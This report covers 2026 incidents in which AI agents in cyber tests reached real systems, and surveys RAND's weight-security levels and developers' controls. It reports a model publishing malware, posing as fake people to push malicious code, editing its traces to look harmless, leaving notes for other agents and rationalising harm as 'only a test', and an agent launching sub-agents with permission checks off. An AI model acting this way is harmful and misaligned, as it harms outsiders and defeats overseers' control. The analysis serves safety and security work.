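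Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely scans new packages for malware, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, Claude had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that everything was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

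An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application using well-known methods. Later in the run, it identified the system as unrelated to the exercise and stopped without prompting.

Anthropic contacted Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. Irregular cooperated with Anthropic's review and began its own investigation.

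In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a batch that its July search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, adds a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system. This happened in January 2026, three months before the earliest case in the July account, and Anthropic didn't notice it for about seven months.

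Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is fairly reassuring about the number of cases at Anthropic, but such a search can miss incidents when the reviewer is a model from the same family as the models under review.

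Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. It also involved Irregular, whose test environments had therefore caused problems for two of its clients. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) includes Google among the companies whose models left test environments and hacked real organisations. The article also reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. Anthropic's search does not support a number that high for its own models, unless most of the escapes were minor.

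### Internet access allowed on purpose

AISI had let its agents use the internet because it wanted to know what a model could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. It had also turned off the developers' cyber safeguards.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the exercise compared two cyber ranges, using seven models. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in about a fifth of its runs. That share is far higher than any in Anthropic's review, but AISI was testing one difficult challenge, while Anthropic was counting runs from many different evaluations.

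In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

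The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only inside an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several attempts came close to succeeding and failed because people were careful.

The agents began acting outside their task on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Later that day, AISI disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the NCSC, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI detected the problem much faster than Anthropic, which took months to find its cases, but this was partly luck. The alert came from general network monitoring, which might not have caught an agent that sent its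 traffic by an ordinary route.

No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox or attacked its internal systems, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented this incident. AISI made a decision about risk when models were weaker and, by its own account, did not revisit it quickly enough.

### Faulty tests or faulty models

In its July account, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment here means that a model reliably acts as its developer intends, including staying within the limits it has been given. Anthropic pointed out that it had instructed Claude to break into a system and had wrongly told it that no real system was within reach. Cyber ranges often include realistic details, so a realistic target does not by itself show that an exercise has gone wrong. Anthropic also saw no sign that any model was pursuing a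 goal of its own.

This explains how the models came to attack real companies, but not why some of them continued. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, and Mythos 5 abandoned a correct conclusion on poor evidence. Anthropic accepted in July that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed about its surroundings.

AISI's incident is harder to blame on the test. AISI had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so an unnoticed connection cannot explain their conduct. AISI did make mistakes. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt implied that they could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. But in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still targeted outsiders.

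Anthropic's view changed over the following weeks. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the September assessment contradicts the July explanation. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic was most concerned about reckless behaviour by Mythos 5. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident* reports that Anthropic found biased reasoning in its models, though less in newer ones, and that extra training could reduce it. Anthropic did not know exactly what caused the biased reasoning. Claude did not coordinate with other agents or try to conceal its actions in any of the four incidents, but both happened in AISI's test.

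AISI then studied the behaviour by putting models into simulated copies of the original evaluation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

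A weakness of these experiments is that the copies really were simulations, so a model that treated the people as simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Mythos 5's answers to the direct questions largely resolve this objection. If it had attacked only because it believed everyone was simulated, it should not have said that real people would suffer. The results therefore suggest that "this is only a test" was often an excuse in the model's reasoning and not always the real cause of its actions.

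Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker results in models from other developers. They advise assessors to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. noze describes this problem in Anthropic's September assessment, where a monitor accepted the reasoning of the model it was supposed to check.

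Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same incident as AISI's analysis, published the same day. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic considered the model's behaviour severe because it had used fake identities to submit malicious code. This differs greatly from the emphasis on operational failure in July, although that concerned a different incident. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they more often recognise when they are being tested, in which case they might behave worse in real use.

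Developers cannot count on more advanced models to behave more appropriately. In July Anthropic cautiously suggested that they might, since only its newest model had stopped. But on 28 September UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Both kinds of failure seem to have been necessary for the harm to occur. The models in Anthropic's and AISI's tests would probably have harmed nobody if their connection had been sealed, and the open connection would have mattered much less if they had shown better judgement. Testers should concentrate on containment, because their job includes testing models that may behave badly. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise calls for test environments that prevent harm however the models behave. People who give an agent internet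 access for ordinary work cannot seal it off, so the findings about behaviour matter more to them. Ordinary safeguards would also help them, and Anthropic says the ones on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in its July cases.

METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. It is to receive additional transcripts and talk to employees who are allowed to discuss confidential information. AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR review its own case. An outside review is particularly useful here because Anthropic built the models, chose the vendor and wrote the first explanation, then had to correct the number of incidents and the emphasis.

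### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) that it could resume most of its work. Several of its teams, with help from the NCSC, had tightened control over internet access, introduced monitoring during the tests, and changed how they design evaluations. Under AISI's earlier commitments, staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and the monitoring should be able to block an action as it happens as well as report it. AISI also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route, since an impossible task may lead a model to try worse methods.

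Anthropic promised to monitor its evaluations continuously, improve its tools for investigating them, and check its vendors more rigorously. Its July account gives no details of the vendor checks. At a minimum, Anthropic and its vendors would need to agree on who confirms that an environment is offline, because in the Irregular cases either company could have discovered the internet access and neither did. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had explained which systems were part of the exercise.

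After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had another problem when a research model gained limited internet access. The company then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI describes new rules under which its frontier training runs have no live internet access. Its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

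In October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also published voluntary guidance on test environments. CyberScoop calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject. The agencies recommend barriers at every layer, from the software around the model to the wider network, and monitoring tools from outside the test environment. They also advise testers to look for notes that agents may have left for one another, as happened at AISI, and want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

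Australian government guidance from November, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends using short-lived credentials and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. It warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. On this view, clearer instructions like those Anthropic describes are useful but do not count as containment.

The US agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that leading companies do almost exactly that in their test environments, because people cannot read the volume of data involved. In Anthropic's search, 9.2 million transcripts remained after the first scan, and a person reading one a minute without a break would need more than 17 years to finish. People can check samples and the most suspicious cases, but fixed technical limits, such as the absence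 of a network connection, have the advantage that a model cannot get around them by persuasion.

### What sealed tests miss

A sealed test can understate what a model could do in an attack. Real attackers download tools, look up documentation and read about recent flaws. The tester can copy some of this material into the test environment beforehand, but has to guess what the model will need, and a missing tool could give the developer false confidence that a capable model is safe to release.

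Instructions create a similar problem. A tester who forbids an agent to deceive anyone learns whether it obeys, but not what it could do for a criminal, who would not give that instruction. Testers may need separate runs to measure what a model will do when told to respect limits and what it can do without that instruction.

Sealed tests may also hide the kind of behaviour that AISI discovered. Mythos 5 invented people and put pressure on a maintainer without being asked to, and AISI found this out because the model could reach real people. AISI has since reproduced the situation in simulation, which is much safer for outsiders. But a model that recognises a simulation may be more careful because it is being watched, or less careful because nobody real can get hurt.

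AISI hopes to keep much of the realism by using fine-grained network controls, which could, for example, let an agent download a tool but not send a message to a stranger. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. Until testers settle that question, they need to publish what each model could reach during a test, because scores on the same range may not be comparable if only one model had internet access.

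## Five levels of security for model weights

A developer protecting its model weights has to decide which attackers to guard against, because measures that stop an amateur with a stolen password may barely slow an intelligence service. In its 2024 study, RAND proposed a common scale for this decision. The scale divides attacks into five categories of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to withstand attacks in the category with the same number.

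### The five operational capacities

RAND defines each capacity by the resources available to a single operation. The last column below shows how many of the 38 attack vectors give an attacker of that capacity more than a 20 percent chance of success against a company with only basic security.

| Capacity | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages | Vectors above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
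| OC1: amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | 10 |
| OC2: lone professional | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | 15 |
| OC3: crime group or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | 29 |
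| OC4: standard state operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | 37 |
| OC5: top-priority state operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | 38 |

The scale classifies operations, not organisations. A capable hacking group's random attacks on many companies count as OC2, but the same group could mount an OC3 operation against a target it cared about. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer therefore has to estimate both what a state can do and how badly it wants the developer's weights.

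The budgets may also overstate the cost of state attacks, because a state that has already paid to develop a hacking tool can reuse it for much less.

### What each level adds

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely thwart" the matching attacker, or most of that attacker's operations. It defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations".

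RAND drew up a benchmark for each level that lists the measures it considers the minimum. It generally put a measure in the lowest level whose attacker has more than a 20 percent chance of using the attack vector that the measure counters. It then adjusted the lists with experts. Each level includes all the measures in the levels below it.

*SL1* consists of ordinary good practice. The developer keeps the weights on internal systems, encrypts them as best it can, logs access to them, updates its software and requires two-factor authentication at login. RAND advises companies at this level to buy established security products, since those built in-house are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them.

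*SL2* extends good security practice to the whole company, so that attackers can't easily get in through a neglected system. The developer keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks every copy. Staff use hardware security keys for sensitive work, guards control entry to the data centres, and outsiders must review the company's security. The SL2 threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

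At *SL3*, the developer assumes that the attacker already has unexpected access, perhaps as an employee. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The developer also sets traps for intruders, and it hires an elite outside red team and gives it access to the design and code. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

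*SL4* is meant to stop states, so the developer can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. Specialised hardware limits how fast data can leave the weight store, and confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The security team needs experience with intelligence agencies, the skill to find zero-day vulnerabilities, and the authority to put security first. The developer also vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the lower levels do.

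SL5 requires the developer to keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use. The developer must supervise everyone who enters, give executives personal protection, and use only hardware and software that it made itself or got from an extremely reliable supplier. If a critical system breaks down, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if customers lose service.

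By RAND's scores, the number of attack vectors with more than a 20 percent chance of success grows most between OC2 and OC3, where it almost doubles. A top-priority operation (OC5) adds only one vector, a military takeover, to those of a standard state operation (OC4). SL5 is much harder to reach than SL4 mainly because the OC5 attacker is better at using the same vectors. OC5 gets the maximum score on 20 of them, compared with nine for OC4.

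The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent at SL3, about 6 percent at SL4 and 0.4 percent at SL5. But one administrator or piece of software may control several layers, so an assessor needs to check that the layers are independent as well as count them.

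### An example: a criminal group

A criminal group that wants to steal and sell weights belongs in OC3. RAND estimates that such a group has more than a 20 percent chance of succeeding with 29 of the 38 vectors, including some in each of the nine categories. The table matches each category with measures from the benchmarks and shows the level at which those measures first appear.

| Category | Feasible vectors | Examples of measures |
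|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 of 4 | Very frequent updates, minimal code around the weights (SL3) |
| Compromising credentials | 4 of 4 | Hardware security keys (SL2), approval by several people (SL3) |
| Undermining access control | 3 of 4 | Two independent layers, red teaming of the login system (SL3) |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 of 3 | Tracking of copies (SL2), central storage and rules enforced by code (SL3) |
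| AI-specific | 4 of 5 | Detection of hostile inputs, limits on queries per account (SL3) |
| Nontrivial access | 2 of 3 | Encryption of weights in transit (SL2), sweeps for hidden devices (SL3) |
| Physical access | 3 of 7 | Guarded data centres (SL2), practice break-ins (SL3) |
| Supply chain | 3 of 3 | Review of suppliers (SL2), suppliers as secure as the developer (SL3) |
| Human intelligence | 3 of 5 | Insider-threat programme, staff training and reporting (SL3) |

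Suppose the group bribes an engineer who works with the weights. At SL2, the engineer might be able to copy them, and the developer might find out only from the logs. At SL3, the group would probably have to corrupt a second employee to get approval, defeat the software that restricts copying, and avoid setting off alarms for unusual activity.

Nine vectors fall outside this example, including planting a trained candidate in the company and reading signals that leak from equipment. An SL3 developer may have no defence against them. Leaving these gaps is reasonable if only criminals want the weights, but a foreign intelligence service could use them. The 20 percent threshold is also a convention, and a vector below it can still succeed.

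### Where developers stand

Developers have tended not to say which level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk given in May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which includes people from AI companies, but the estimate was informal. Outside firms have published very little that would confirm or contradict it.

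Thiergart said in the talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which the SL2 benchmark forbids. This suggests that even SL2 was incomplete in places. A stolen laptop could expose the weights even if the company met nearly every other requirement.

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out what protection a company will apply once a model reaches a given level of danger, are another source of evidence. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo found the 2025 commitments inadequate. Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which would not protect against crime groups or insiders, for models that would substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that significantly raised the likelihood of biological or chemical terrorism. Nevo was the lead author of RAND's study and judges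 companies by its scale. Both companies may have better security than they promised, and OpenAI has since changed its safety rules.

Nevo argues that developers will probably spend too little on security if left alone, because much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people and a company that spends heavily may fall behind rivals that do not. Both reasons apply more strongly at SL4 and SL5, where the measures cost more and the main threat is to national security.

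### What SL5 would demand

In 2024, RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force wants US developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, so it is writing a technical standard and building prototypes. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, it has about 50 participants, including AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers, data centre operators and security specialists.

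That goal means preparing the parts that take years, so that a developer can switch to SL5 quickly if a model turns out to be dangerous or strategically important. It does not require anyone to work under SL5 conditions now. The slowest parts are constructing facilities, procuring hardware and developing in-house expertise. A developer that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would need to have started on these already. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* similarly argues that data centre security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the outset, and that some cannot be added later. Yet companies are building data centres at an unprecedented rate, and IAPS does not expect these facilities to withstand advanced state attackers.

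Full-scale SL5 facilities would be expensive, but perhaps not prohibitively so. Nevo estimates that they would cost tens of billions of dollars. For comparison, US data centre operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to IAPS. Nevo proposes that the US government own the SL5 facilities and run them in partnership with companies, after testing the design in small pilot facilities that run trained models but do not train new ones.

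The cost in speed may be the greater obstacle, though nobody has a reliable figure for it. Thiergart argues that developers cannot simply copy the methods of secret government programmes:

- Many of their technical staff are not US citizens, and the companies could not replace them.
- US security clearances take too long for the industry.
- Dividing researchers into closed groups, as secret programmes do, would slow their work too much.
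- Few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote site beside the data centre.

Thiergart also left open whether a developer could keep offering its model to customers at SL5 at all.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running models that have already been trained, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build one today. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. For the most critical components, engineers would use formal methods, mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified.

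This is much more optimistic than the 2024 study, but the facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It could protect a model that a government uses for intelligence analysis. It would not suit a frequently updated public chatbot with millions of users, and it would not protect the weights during training.

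### Can anyone keep weights from a determined state?

Some security practitioners think nobody can provide the protection that SL5 is meant to give. A developer has to use its weights constantly, so it can't lock them away like a document in a safe, and an attacker with 1,000 people and several years needs to succeed only once. These practitioners think no set of measures would give a developer even an 80 percent chance of resisting such an attacker for two years. Several of the experts whom RAND interviewed in 2024 also disagreed sharply about the top levels. Their views ranged from the belief that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation to the belief that the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker.

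The sceptics also doubt that companies would adopt the measures. They have seen organisations ask for the highest level of protection, reject what it requires, then install something weaker and call it equivalent. The SL5 benchmark includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network". A completely isolated network should have no external connections to limit, so a company under commercial pressure might treat this wording as permission for many exceptions.

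RAND agrees with part of this. In 2024 it considered off-the-shelf products and standard practice insufficient to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. SL5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations, but not all of them. The remaining disagreement is largely about what a developer would give up. The sceptics seem right about a commercial model in constant public use, and RAND's 2026 design reaches SL5 only by removing most of what makes such a model convenient. Nobody has yet shown that such a facility can withstand a real OC5 operation.

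Incomplete protection can still be worthwhile. Thiergart argues that even if developers cannot make theft impossible, they can make it much more expensive. The leading states can run only a few OC5 operations at a time, so a developer that stops everything below that level forces a state to choose between the developer's weights and other important targets. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo thinks a government crash programme to build advanced AI would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with its own AI project, such as China.

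An SL5 claim would also be hard to check. A commercial security firm cannot fully imitate an intelligence service, and a developer may not notice that its weights have been stolen. Nevo therefore proposes that US intelligence and military agencies attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, physical intrusion and deception, with some tests starting from an insider's credentials. These tests would provide much better evidence than a commercial penetration test, but the public might never see the results.

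### Levels as checklists

Another objection to all five levels is that a company can adopt every listed measure and still be insecure, either because it carries them out badly or because the list omits something important. Managers may also prefer a measure that an auditor will count to one that addresses their company's main weakness.

RAND acknowledges this risk and says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Security teams should adapt them to their own systems. But RAND also warns that companies left to define their own requirements may reach "wildly different conceptions" of good security. These differences matter more when a security failure would harm the public as well as the company. Common levels at least let a regulator or customer ask two developers the same question.

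The objection is strongest when someone treats a level as an average, because an attacker can choose the weakest route. The benchmarks partly address this problem by including elite red teaming from SL3 and, at SL4, requiring the developer to repeatedly try to steal its own weights. An assessor should rely more on the results of these tests than on the number of measures in place.

The scale also needs updating as AI improves. RAND measures attackers by the people and money they have, but a capable model can replace some of both. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range with a median of $168 of computing, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget. The range had no human defenders, so the result does not show that amateurs can now steal a leading developer's weights. Still, it suggests that a developer worried only about small groups may need a higher security level than it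 would have in 2024.

### Protecting know-how as well as weights

RAND's July 2026 study extends the framework from weights to a developer's know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 experts, identified the 44 attack vectors described earlier, and defined five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker. The new levels supplement the protection of weights rather than replace it, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. A company may choose different levels, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its know-how.

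These techniques can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that obtained a leading developer's methods could save much of the time needed to develop them.

Know-how is harder to guard than model weights, which a developer can restrict to a few servers. Someone may be able to explain a valuable technique in a few sentences. Many engineers need to know a technique to use it, so it exists in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Outsiders can sometimes infer it from how a product behaves.

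Some of the most valuable ideas are among the easiest to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. The experts considered several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed credentials and former employees, because these routes depend mostly on the defender's mistakes. However, other researchers may discover the same technique within weeks, after which there is little reason to protect it.

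The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. At ISL2, this can be done informally by telling only the teams that need to know. ISL3 introduces formal compartments with access lists and codewords, and bans personal devices from AI research. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and staff must follow strict rules on foreign travel and report certain relationships. The company may also plant false information to trace leaks. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on the protected techniques from home, and some staff might live on site.

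ISL1 and ISL2 mostly consist of normal company security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect noticeable limits on daily work to begin at ISL3. The higher levels could slow research, since researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the cost, while most from intelligence agencies thought them essential against states. The experts mostly agreed that measures that would slow work or hinder collaboration were both necessary and disruptive, but disagreed about whether the protection justified the disruption for a particular company.

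## Controls on storage, access and outgoing data

A developer reaches a security level through many separate controls, each of which blocks only some ways of stealing weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls at one company. Anthropic adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter tier of its own safety policy, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model needed this tier but could not rule it out. The security measures included more than 100 new controls, aimed at attackers such as criminal groups, corporate spies and untargeted state campaigns. RAND's similarly named SL3 covers many of the same outside attackers, but it also covers insiders whom ASL-3 leaves out.

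### Few copies, in known places

Every copy of the weights gives a thief another target, and a developer can't guard a copy it doesn't know about. In RAND's stricter design, the developer keeps a small number of centrally managed copies, perhaps one each for training, research and the public service, and researchers cannot make another. The machines that hold these copies do not run any less secure software. A new data centre still needs a full copy, which several people, including a senior executive, must approve.

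Technical settings can enforce such a rule. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described cloud controls that stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. These controls work only where the company manages the settings, and a search for stray copies may still miss a partial or compressed one. The number of places that store weights also tends to grow. Anthropic sells access to Claude directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company expects protection to get harder as it adds computing from providers whose security varies.

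Encryption makes a stored copy of the weights unreadable without a key, so someone who steals a disk must also obtain the key. RAND recommends at least 256-bit encryption, a separate system for managing the keys, and a login before anyone can use one. These measures don't stop an intruder who takes over an account or program with permission to decrypt the weights. Ordinary chips can also use the weights only after decryption, which leaves them exposed during use. Confidential computing tries to protect them at that stage.

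### Fewer people and programs with access

When a developer removes someone's access to the weights, attackers have one fewer account to hijack and one fewer employee to bribe. RAND suggested letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with restricted output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies.

Many researchers never need to read the weights, so the developer can give them a reviewed service that takes in data and returns only results. For more flexible work, the developer can let them run any code but limit the amount of output, or have them use an isolated computer in a room that storage devices can't enter or leave. The reviewed service is hard to design safely. RAND warns that a program that returns a single weight on request could reveal all of them if someone ran it often enough.

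Anthropic also tries to make stolen logins less useful. Staff sign in with hardware keys on approved devices, and privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour. Anthropic's systems reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. An attacker who controls an employee's approved laptop may still meet most of these conditions.

AI agents need the same limits. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was logging or monitoring these agents, so Anthropic learned about them only from the damage. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic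 has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass. Until then, the lack of monitoring could also have hidden an agent that an outsider had taken over.

### Approval by a second person

At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights authenticates with a physical key, gives a reason, and gets a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. An attacker who hijacks one account is therefore less likely to reach the weights, and the security team has fewer sessions to watch.

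Similar rules apply to code, since someone who can change the security software may be able to read the weights without permission. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes and a cryptographic signature on each one. To save time, it uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files.

Two employees can collude, and an approver who sees many routine requests may stop reading them. A more ordinary weakness is a way to bypass approval. RAND insists that nobody should be able to force a change through or edit the files directly. Anthropic's plans in 2025 included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so its controls evidently had some then.

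### Approved software and checked suppliers

Anthropic lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. This blocks unfamiliar malware whether it arrives by email, download or USB stick. Anthropic claims only that the measure, together with its monitoring software, stops less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program or misuse its normal functions. The list of approved programs is also awkward to maintain in a company whose staff write new software every day, and each exception weakens the protection.

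Attackers can also get in through software and services that the developer buys. Anthropic scans outside code for known flaws, verifies software packages, and buys hardware from a restricted list of vendors. Partners that host its models must have equivalent controls, including code review by several people, audit logs and penetration tests.

Supplier checks failed in a case that came to light in April 2026. Acting on an outside tip, Anthropic found that a few contractors who labelled data for its vendors had used a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Claude Mythos Preview for about two of them. The case appears to be the vendor breach that the press reported in April. The contractors did not reach any weights, and Anthropic contained the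 problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

### Insiders and logs

Some thieves will be insiders with authorized access. Developers can screen applicants, train staff to report suspicious approaches, and watch for unusual use of sensitive systems. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included honeypots, which are traps that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, including fake model weights (Anthropic, 2026). An alert from a honeypot is therefore more informative than an alert about a large download, which may be ordinary work. Honeypots are less useful against an insider who knows which files are real.

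Logs let the security team notice a theft or reconstruct it afterwards. RAND recommends storing them so that people can add entries but not edit them, and combining automatic alerts with human review of a sample. Two of the RAND study's authors point out in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that an advanced intruder can copy the weights without altering them, so checking files for tampering is no substitute for logs.

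Logging can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its traffic from human feedback vendors without the filters that block biological misuse. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the logging of anything they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had access, and the gap covered some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. This safeguard failure did not expose the weights, but a single setting could disable the logging of weight access in the same way.

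Even working monitors may check only a small share of traffic. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic checks all of some kinds of internal agent traffic, but one monitor samples only 0.2 percent of certain other traffic in which models use tools. If each exchange were sampled independently at that rate, there would be about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of 100 suspicious exchanges. Anthropic aims by January 2027 to have central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI systems search them for worrying behaviour by employees and models.

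### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights. It calls this limit, known as an egress bandwidth control, more unusual and experimental than its other controls. Model weights are far larger than most other outgoing data, so a thief must either send data for a long time or exceed the limit and risk an alarm. Security systems can then block the suspicious traffic.

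The weights of a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up 2 terabytes. Sending them would take about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, or about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

These times are too long if the thief doesn't need the whole file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only four bits (half a byte) per weight, and that part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. It advises developers to assume that a model's effective size is at most a tenth of its size in memory.

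| What the thief takes (illustrative) | Size | At 10 megabytes a second | At 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight at two bytes | 2 terabytes | 2.3 days | 231 days |
| Every weight at half a byte | 500 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| One-tenth of the original size | 200 gigabytes | 5.6 hours | 23 days |
| A quarter of the weights at half a byte | 125 gigabytes | 3.5 hours | 14 days |

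The extra time helps only if someone notices the theft before it is complete. Anthropic took seven months to notice the Claude Opus 4.6 break-in. That case involved a different kind of monitoring, but a similar delay here would use up nearly all of the 231 days.

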